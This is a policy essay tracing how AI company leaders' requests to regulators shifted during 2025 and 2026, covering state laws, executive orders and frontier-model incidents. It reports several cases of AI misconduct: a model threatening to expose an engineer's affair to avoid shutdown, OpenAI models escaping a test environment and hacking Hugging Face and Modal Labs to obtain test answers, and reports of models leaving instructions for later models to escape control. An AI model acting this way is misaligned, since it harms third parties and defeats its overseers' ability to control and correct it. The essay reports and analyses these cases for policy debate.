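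Altman's written statement left out a warning that OpenAI had published three weeks earlier. In the safety report for its o3 and o4-mini models, the company said that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. When Ossoff pressed him in 2023 to name abilities that should make a model subject to licensing, Altman gave help with biological agents as one example. OpenAI's models were therefore close to needing a licence, by roughly his own earlier standard, when he called prior approval disastrous.

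### Superintelligence soon, daily life much the same

A month later Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, a calmer and more ambitious forecast. The singularity is an old name for the point at which technology improves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence, but that so far this was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Robots did not yet walk the streets and people still died of disease, but AI was already helping researchers build better AI, which he called a larval version of recursive self-improvement. He expected systems in 2026 that could work out novel insights, and thought robots might do real-world tasks in 2027.

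*Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year* (Zeff, 2025) describes a familiar pattern in Altman's essay of promoting AGI as near while playing down its arrival. Altman expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he expected people to adapt, as they had after the industrial revolution. A legislator who accepts this has less reason to act in advance.

The calm of recent years is weak evidence for that conclusion. Altman wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. If he is right, the past would look uneventful whether or not the next few years turn out to be manageable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

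Altman proposed that developers first solve the alignment problem, by making sure that AI systems learn and pursue what people collectively want over the long term. They would then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, within "broad bounds" that society would set. He did not say who would judge whether the alignment problem had been solved. In 2023, he and his co-founders had wanted an international inspectorate to judge questions like that.

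Altman also noted in the essay that a small misalignment, multiplied by hundreds of millions of users, can do a great deal of harm. This is an argument for regulating existing products, though he did not use it that way. Gary Marcus had made a similar point in 2023 when he proposed safety reviews for any system with about 100 million users.

### OpenAI's rules for today and for superintelligence

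OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published on November 6, is the clearest account of what the company now wanted from governments. It begins by almost reversing the first half of the leaders' message. OpenAI wrote that most people still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, and that the gap between how they used it and what it could do was "immense". It added that systems that could beat the smartest people in some intellectual competitions seemed about 80 percent of the way to being an AI researcher, despite serious weaknesses. The company expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones from 2028.

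OpenAI then described two schools of thought. In the first, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, so society has time to adapt and conventional policy works. OpenAI put AI at around today's level in this category. It argued that most developers, and almost all uses of today's technology, should therefore face "minimal additional regulatory burdens", and certainly not a patchwork of fifty state laws. In the second, superintelligence develops and spreads faster than anything before it. OpenAI argued that if society cannot adapt to it in the normal way, typical regulation probably cannot do much either. Companies would instead need to work closely with the executive branches of several governments, especially on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

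On this account, today's models need few new rules and the rules legislatures usually write would not be enough for superintelligence, so legislators have little to do in either case. OpenAI's wording allows for exceptions, since "most developers" need not include OpenAI and "almost all" uses leaves some out, but the company named none. It also said that the industry might have to slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement, and that labs should agree on shared safety standards, which would depend on the labs' consent.

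The larger omission is that OpenAI did not specify which rules should apply to systems between the two categories, or who would decide that the second category had begun. It expected that systems could soon do tasks that take a person days or weeks, which would put them above today's level without making them superintelligent. In 2023 its founders had been equally vague about their capability threshold, but they had at least proposed audits and inspections for projects above it.

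It is also doubtful that slow adaptation implies weak regulation. Schools and employers may struggle to adapt to superintelligence even if the law still reaches the few companies able to build it. OpenAI can reasonably reply that legislatures are slow, some tests involve weapons secrets, and no country's law binds the others. Executive agencies are better placed to handle these problems, but they need legal powers, as the Biden administration found when it had to rely on an old defence law to require reports from AI companies.

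OpenAI's case for leaving current models alone had therefore changed. In 2023 the founders had argued that existing models posed risks like those of other internet technologies, and Altman had called them weak. By late 2025 the company said current models were far more capable than most people realised, but it still wanted few new rules for them because society seemed to be coping. In December, Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* that the world had done a good job so far of limiting the downsides. He also wrote that OpenAI was almost certain to build superintelligence within ten more years, which is a looser forecast than "close".

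### AI as a normal technology

The phrase "normal technology" was already familiar from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor also see AI as a tool that people can control, but they don't expect a sudden break after which different rules would apply. They find the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

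Narayanan and Kapoor argued that new AI methods, the products that use them, and people's adoption of those products move at different speeds. Electric generators were common for nearly forty years before they did much for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. AI adoption also looked slower when measured by hours of use instead of number of users. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but this was little evidence that it could practise law, since exams reward what language models do best. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected the largest economic effects to take decades.

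Narayanan and Kapoor opposed licences for powerful models. They argued that the knowledge needed to build such models is widespread, so licensing would eventually fail to contain them, and a society that had relied on it would have few other defences. They preferred resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They wanted considerably more from government than OpenAI did, although their position might look like OpenAI's first category. They supported transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory incident reporting, and protection for whistleblowers. They wrote that governments "can and must" regulate highly consequential uses, and called the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. A review in Jotwell added that their argument does not extend to laws against current harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

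Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because criminals can use AI without the reorganisation that slows its adoption in industry. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They write that their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers and whether governments invest in defence. They acknowledge that governments have invested too little, and that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency and audits, which both they and their opponents support.

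Falling prices make that investment more urgent. Altman told senators that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and OpenAI's November paper put the recent rate at about fortyfold. For a task that costs $1,000 today, the two rates give, after two years:

$1,000 ÷ 10² = $10

$1,000 ÷ 40² ≈ $0.63

A dangerous ability would therefore not stay expensive for long. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about restricting such abilities to a few licensed companies, but it also leaves less time to build the defences they prefer. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that their view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it does not count against their evidence on adoption.

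### Hassabis on "PhD intelligences"

Hassabis thought his competitors were overstating what current models could do. OpenAI had described GPT-5, released in August 2025, as PhD-level, according to Analytics India Magazine. At a conference in September, Hassabis called such talk "a nonsense". According to the Singju Post's *Transcript* (2025), he said the models had some PhD-level abilities but not across the board, and could still make simple mistakes in school mathematics and counting if someone phrased the question in a certain way. He also said they could not keep learning after training or propose a new scientific hypothesis. He suggested a test in which a system with no knowledge from after 1901 would try to discover special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905.

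Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away and thought it probably needed one or two more breakthroughs. But *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as saying three to five years on another occasion, just after he listed similar weaknesses.

As a rival of OpenAI, Hassabis had a commercial reason to deflate its claims, but his examples were fair. He did not present them as a reason to exempt current models from regulation, and they would not have been a good one, because a model that miscounts can still give useful help with a virus. The Future of Life Institute, which tracks how AI companies discuss extreme risks, found that Google DeepMind's leaders discussed them regularly in interviews while Google's did not. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said at a Paris summit in February 2025 that the biggest risk could be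 missing out.

### Amodei and the ten-year ban

Amodei, whose forecast was among the nearest, had repeatedly warned that "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He also thought AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Unlike Altman, he concluded that governments should keep the power to regulate.

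On May 22, two weeks after Altman's testimony, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. It offered no federal rules in their place, so it went further than Altman's request for a single light framework. Amodei opposed the ban in a New York Times essay on June 5. He argued that AI might change the world fundamentally within two years, and that nobody could predict what it would be like in ten. He said a ban would prevent states from acting while leaving the country without a national policy.

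In the same essay, Amodei described a test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down, so his evidence came from an existing model. He asked Congress to make leading developers publish how they test their models, how they plan to limit risks to national security, and why they consider a model safe to release. In exchange for such a law, he accepted that it could override state laws. This proposal was much milder than the mandatory pre-release tests he had proposed in 2023. In 2026 he argued that transparency was no longer enough.

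The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates senators' enthusiasm for regulating AI, because supporters of the ban such as Cruz also voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. A compromise to shorten it to five years had collapsed the day before. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove the ban, wanted states to remain free to protect children and musicians from harms caused by existing products until Congress passed its own laws. The vote shows that senators would not suspend state law for the sake of a race with China, but it offers little evidence that forecasts of AGI influenced them.

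### California acts on incomplete evidence

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for rules based on evidence, and the expert group he convened published its report on June 17. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that besides harm already observed, officials can use evidence from comparisons with other industries, simulations, and tests in which experts try to make a system misbehave. They wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

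That comparison is too strong, because the physics of nuclear weapons is far better understood than the behaviour of AI models, and the report itself calls the science of testing models immature. But its recommendations can be justified with less certainty than the comparison suggests. The report proposed that companies publish information about their safety practices and report serious incidents, that outside researchers have legal protection to test models, and that employees be free to raise concerns. These measures produce evidence, and they are a fairly small burden if the danger turns out to be small. The report took no position on any bill. Fei-Fei Li, one of its three leaders, had publicly opposed SB 1047, so its call for safeguards is hard to dismiss as the work of that bill's supporters.

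Its tobacco and energy examples concern companies that knew about harms and withheld or misrepresented the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues said they were not attributing the same motives to AI companies. They concluded from the examples that officials should use an industry's expertise but verify its claims independently.

They also described what had changed in the nine months since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Researchers had found more signs that models could deceive their developers and recognise when someone was testing them.

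Much of this came from the companies' own safety documents. While Altman was telling senators about growth and competition, OpenAI's technical staff were publishing warnings about existing models, and California's experts read them. The companies influenced the argument for regulation in this case, but through documents few members of the public would see.

### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Wiener amended his new bill, SB 53, the following month to include the group's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)), and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, while OpenAI had urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed the EU's code of practice or had a testing agreement with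 a federal agency.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* describes a further duty to send the state regular summaries of risks from models that a company uses internally, which gives officials some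 view of models before the public sees them.

New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June. That version would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after negotiating changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

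| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York), as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Models | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
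| Permission needed to release | No | No |

Both laws require much less than the licensing Altman proposed in 2023, and in several respects less than SB 1047. California gives companies fifteen days to report incidents, the period Anthropic had requested unsuccessfully the year before. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The expert group had wanted officials to trust but verify, but the law relies more on trust than on verification. ARI quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

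The compute threshold had not changed since Biden's 2023 order, but its effect had. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current model meets the threshold and that it lies several orders of magnitude above current training runs. This is wrong, since Epoch AI had identified Grok-3 as above the threshold in February 2025. The statement is also hard to reconcile with Brookings' estimate that five to eight companies already fall under the law, because Wiener described the bill as applying only to companies that had trained such a model, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. SB 53 was therefore the first American law on frontier models to cover a general-purpose model already on sale when the law took effect. It did so because California kept an old threshold until a model had passed it, not because the state had decided that current models were dangerous.

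### Washington and Brussels pull back

The Trump administration tried again to stop states from regulating AI. After Congress left preemption out of the annual defence bill, the president signed an executive order on December 11 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered burdensome. States that kept such laws risked losing some broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. But the order gave companies reason to hope that courts or Congress would eventually free them from the state rules.

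On November 19 the European Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to sixteen months, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. It left the duties for the most capable models in place. The delay therefore helped companies that sell AI for uses such as hiring more than it helped OpenAI or Anthropic. The Commission justified the delay by citing cost and competitiveness, not by claiming that current AI was harmless.

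### Why the requests changed

The change of government is the most obvious explanation for Altman's reversal, but it better explains why he publicly rejected prior approval than why his company disliked binding rules. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) noted that he spoke with a different party in power. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was mainly representing his business and fitting in with the mood. But OpenAI had already resisted specific rules in Europe in 2023 and California in 2024, when Biden was president.

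Competition with China gave the companies a coherent argument against requiring approval before release, but a weak one against requiring them to publish safety plans. Altman told senators that America's lead was "not a huge amount of time", and one senator put it at about six months. A three-month review before each release would use up half of that. But a company can train its next model while officials examine the last one, so a review would delay sales more than research. Smith and Altman did stress sales, arguing that the winner would be the country whose technology the world adopted. Amodei was at least as worried about China and still supported transparency laws.

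OpenAI also needed a great deal of money. It was planning $500 billion of data centres with its partners, and in the week of the hearing it announced a new corporate structure that Altman said would let it raise the necessary capital. Investors have reason to like a forecast of AGI within four years and to dislike a licensing requirement that could block the product. Unlike the other explanations, this one accounts for both halves of the message. However, the evidence is circumstantial, and Anthropic was also raising billions from investors.

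Altman said he had learned more about how the world works and had become more afraid of regulation going too far. This is a change of mind about governments rather than AI, and OpenAI still described the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic in November. But his tone about AI had softened. The Future of Life Institute contrasts his 2023 remark about "lights out for all of us" with his 2025 prediction that living through the singularity would feel "impressive but manageable". He may have been sincere, since ChatGPT had reached hundreds of millions of people without a catastrophe. However, OpenAI objected to particular laws before his tone changed, so his new beliefs are unlikely to be the main cause of its opposition.

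The comparison with Anthropic suggests that company interest and political convenience mattered more than the forecasts did. Amodei and Altman both expected AGI or something like it within a few years, and faced the same competitors and the same administration, yet they asked for different things. Anthropic's dissent drew criticism from the White House, whose AI adviser, David Sacks, accused the company in October of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. In a public reply, Amodei stressed how much Anthropic agreed with the administration about American leadership, and defended the company's support for SB 53.

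## January to August 2026: leaders say the danger has reached existing models

Amodei began 2026 asking governments for little more than the transparency laws he had supported the year before. His company then built a model it considered too dangerous to sell to the public, and by June he wanted governments to be able to block a model's release.

### Amodei's position in January

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) gave his gravest warnings about a system that nobody had built, which he saw as a danger to civilisation. He called it "powerful AI" and defined it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it might be only one to two years away, but could be considerably further off.

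He made a weaker claim about the present, that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. He saw a decent chance that governments would eventually need much stronger measures, but said this would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today" and on governments knowing enough about the danger to write rules that could reduce it. Until then he favoured limited rules, while people learned whether the evidence supported stricter ones.

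Amodei's reasoning was partly political. He thought some of the least sensible people had dominated the discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024 and had demanded extreme action without evidence. After the backlash, he wrote, AI's opportunities rather than its risks drove many political decisions. Even Amodei, who warned about AI more than most of his rivals, was still telling governments in January that they lacked grounds for strict rules. But he had named the kind of evidence that would change his mind, and Anthropic announced evidence of that kind within about three months.

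### Anthropic holds back Mythos

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual skill at hacking, and declined to release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix software flaws. Anthropic reported that Mythos had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, across critical infrastructure. It warned that without safeguards, such abilities could make cyberattacks more frequent and more destructive.

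Anthropic was now describing a serious danger in a finished model and giving up sales because of it. That makes the warning more credible than a forecast, which a company can make while giving up little. But a reputation for building the most powerful model also helps a company raise money, and Anthropic was seeking investors. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in early June, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

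Outside tests supported much of what Anthropic had claimed. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks and called the model a step up in a field that was already advancing rapidly. But Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

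The fullest review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 11, 2026). It separates two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together, finding a flaw in software and then writing an exploit that uses the flaw to make the software misbehave. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older tests.

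The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched harder. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than those tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities were not just "hype", and that it was clearly a large advance at writing exploits but less clearly one at finding flaws.

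A seven-month lead also means that other models would reach the same level by about November if the trend held. Anthropic's restriction gave defenders time to repair their software, but it could not stop anyone else from releasing a similar model.

### Trump's executive order

The announcement "set off alarm bells across Silicon Valley and Washington", according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The White House drafted an order on reviewing frontier models, and several companies planned to send executives to a signing ceremony on May 21. Trump called it off. He told reporters that America was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former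 AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

Trump signed a revised version without a ceremony on June 2, the day OpenAI published its lobbying paper (Khan dates the order to June 1). The final order gave the government 30 days with a new model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, down from 90 in the draft. The delay weakened the review, but cooperation had already been voluntary in the draft.

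Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), defines a "covered frontier model" by its ability to hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to develop the tests and design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model qualifies, work with officials to choose trusted partners, and give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before those partners get it. The partners may get it well before the public does. This process closely resembles Project Glasswing, except that the government gets access first. The order states that none of this authorises mandatory licensing or approval.

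Trump's order tests directly for hacking skill, which avoids the weaknesses of the compute threshold in Biden's order, but it ignores all other dangers, including biological weapons. The threshold in Trump's order is classified, so the public cannot tell whether a model on sale exceeds it. A developer can avoid finding out whether its model exceeds the threshold by not asking.

Trump's order treats the danger as current. It directed agencies to begin strengthening the government's own computers within 30 days, and to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials would coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Officials who thought dangerous models were years away would have had little reason to set such deadlines. Biden's order had obliged companies to report their training runs and test results, so it is hard to accept Tech Policy Press's (2026) claim that Trump's order, although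 voluntary, "exceeded any prior federal intervention in the AI industry".

### Amodei's case for binding rules

On June 10, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why he had asked for so little until then. He wrote that people who took AI's risks seriously had suspected it would reshape all of policy within a few years, but to anyone who looked only at what it could do at the time, it resembled the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency. This made it hard to persuade most policymakers to do more than leave the industry alone.

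Even a willing legislature would have struggled to write good rules, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy, Amodei wrote that when a company commits to a fixed list of precautions for future models, the ones that matter little are likely to take up 95 percent of the work, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. Laws are much harder to revise than company policies. Anthropic had therefore settled for transparency rules, supporting SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois, so that the evidence they produced could guide stricter rules later.

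Amodei is right that rules are hard to draft, but he puts too much of the blame for inaction on policymakers. In 2023 senators of both parties were ready to license AI. The EU wrote duties for models of GPT-4's class, and California's legislature passed SB 1047. Company leaders had also encouraged policymakers to see AI as an ordinary technology by telling them how limited current models were, as Anthropic did in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047. Amodei acknowledges his mixed feelings about that bill in a footnote, but he does not mention that he had asked the Senate for mandatory safety tests in 2023. His new proposal was partly a return to that request.

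He wrote that "now the risks are clearly here" and that it was time for binding regulation. His main evidence was Mythos, which he thought had proved beyond doubt that AI models were tools of national and global strategic importance. He still placed other dangers in the future, writing that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting autonomously "may not be far behind". His claim that the risks were already here therefore went further than his evidence, which was almost entirely about hacking.

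Amodei compared frontier models to aeroplanes and proposed regulating them much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Developers would have to submit models above a compute threshold to a qualified outside tester, either a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The tester would assess four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. To prevent political favouritism, the government could use this power only against the four dangers. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights from theft, try to break their own defences, and report serious incidents promptly.

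Anthropic published a legislative framework with the essay (Anthropic, 2026). The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That compute threshold equals Europe's and is a tenth of California's. Anthropic said that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capability might eventually be better. Two years earlier, it had asked California to let officials raise the threshold as evidence came in.

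Anthropic also urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, the Miami Herald reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*.

Amodei still distinguished between present and future models. He thought later systems might be less like aeroplanes than like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and might need more aggressive rules, but he did not want to "get ahead of ourselves" by writing those rules yet. He had reasoned the same way in January, but his estimate of current models had since changed, and with it his view of the rules they needed immediately.

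### OpenAI wants tests without a power to block

Altman was in Washington the week before with a different request. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relied on people familiar with his message, reported that he urged lawmakers not to require federal approval before a model's release. He wanted Congress to give the Commerce Department more money for testing, and to hire scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. OpenAI's lobbying paper was consistent with his position on approval. The evaluator it proposed could not block a model's release (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

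By then both companies thought government experts should examine the strongest models, which would make little sense if those models were harmless. They disagreed about what should happen when a model fails. Altman would let the developer decide, though officials could warn the public or use any other powers they had. He had moved away from his 2023 proposal for an agency that could revoke licences, but his position was still consistent with 2025, when he had called prior approval disastrous.

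A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, falls between the two. According to the law firm King & Spalding, it would make developers give the government access to their most capable models before release, but would not require them to get approval or fix problems found in testing. It defines those models by capability and sets no fixed compute threshold.

OpenAI also objected to how other people talked about AI. In April its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that a man had allegedly thrown a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home the week before, and that police had found a manifesto warning of human extinction. Lehane criticised both people who promised everyone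 a life of leisure in a beachside house and the "doomers", who he said had a very dark view of humanity. He said that extreme predictions had failed to come true, and that AI companies should explain the benefits much better.

Angelo found some support for this in employment. In a February survey of 6,000 executives, most had seen little effect from AI on their operations, and national employment was still growing. But neither fact bears on whether a model can break into a computer. Amodei rejected the complaint in his June essay. He wrote that many people in the industry thought AI needed "better marketing", but that the public worried because it correctly saw that the risks were real.

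### The government takes a released model offline

On June 12, two days after Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block releases, the Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers to restrict two Anthropic models. Anthropic had just released one of them, Fable 5, which was built on Mythos and had safeguards meant to keep users away from its hacking skills. The other was a more restricted relative, Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for everyone.

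A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards prompted the directive, according to MLex (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

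Anthropic also wrote that its safeguards made Fable's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". Amodei's essay was about what such models can do without safeguards, so the two claims are consistent. But after two months of stressing how dangerous the underlying model was, the company was now stressing how ordinary its product was. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quoted, wrote that if a company describes its product as a munition in every press release, "eventually a government takes you at ...", and he thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself.

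Hostility towards Anthropic is another plausible explanation. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, said he could not tell whether officials were attacking Anthropic in particular or were extremely hawkish about national security.

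The department lifted the controls on June 30, after eighteen days. DW reported that by then the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, adds that officials had found abilities in GPT-5.6 similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models. Trump had stated in his order that it did not require approval, but within a month his administration had interrupted or delayed the newest models of two leading labs, and it had published few rules about how it decided.

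### OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face

On July 16 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agent was its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

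OpenAI lowered the safeguards on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, to test their hacking skills. The models escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers. They were active on the internet for more than four days and also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

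Because of the lowered safeguards, the incident is weak evidence about what GPT-5.6 Sol would do for an ordinary customer, but much stronger evidence about what existing models can do and about OpenAI's ability to contain them. Nobody had asked the models to attack a real company, and that company noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

The incident changed how Altman talked. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said OpenAI had paused training because of it. He told the podcast Invest Like the Best that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare for new capabilities. On July 29 he told reporters at the Capitol that he had talked to White House officials about the need for pacing.

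### Lab employees ask for a way to slow down

The day before, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs had published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

They were mainly concerned with recursive self-improvement. As AI automates more of the research, they wrote, capabilities might advance faster than anyone can understand or control. Society might then need more time, but no company or country could risk slowing down alone, and the world lacked the tools for everyone to slow down together. They asked only that the US government "support an international effort" to develop those tools, a request reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

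The statement did not ask any company to slow down, though in September several leaders called for a slower pace. Peter Wildeford, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause but not a pause itself. Some signatories went further, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race.

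The statement's main argument is older than the attack on Hugging Face, though given the timing, the attack probably persuaded some people to sign. OpenAI's founders had raised the idea of pacing AI development in 2023. On June 4, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause it and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. The statement shows that many people inside rival labs now shared the concern, but because its 1,200 signers volunteered, their number doesn't measure how common the concern was among all employees.

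### Congress questions the companies

The first formal questions from the House were bipartisan. On August 3, Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, requested a briefing from OpenAI, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026).

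A week later, 29 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas and Doris Matsui of California, sent OpenAI 23 questions to answer by August 24. In their letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), they asked when each stage of the attack happened, whether OpenAI was monitoring the models, and how often its models had exceeded their authorised limits in the past year. They also asked whether any model had left instructions to help later models escape the company's control, as Reuters had reported, and what OpenAI still did not know.

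According to the members, OpenAI released a model in February that it rated as high risk for cybersecurity, but left out certain safeguards that its own safety policy prescribed. OpenAI's stated reason was that the model could not act autonomously for long periods, though it acknowledged that same month that it had no robust tests for this ability. If their account is right, OpenAI used an untested claim about a model's limits to justify weaker precautions. The members asked what OpenAI would do now that its models had clearly shown such autonomy.

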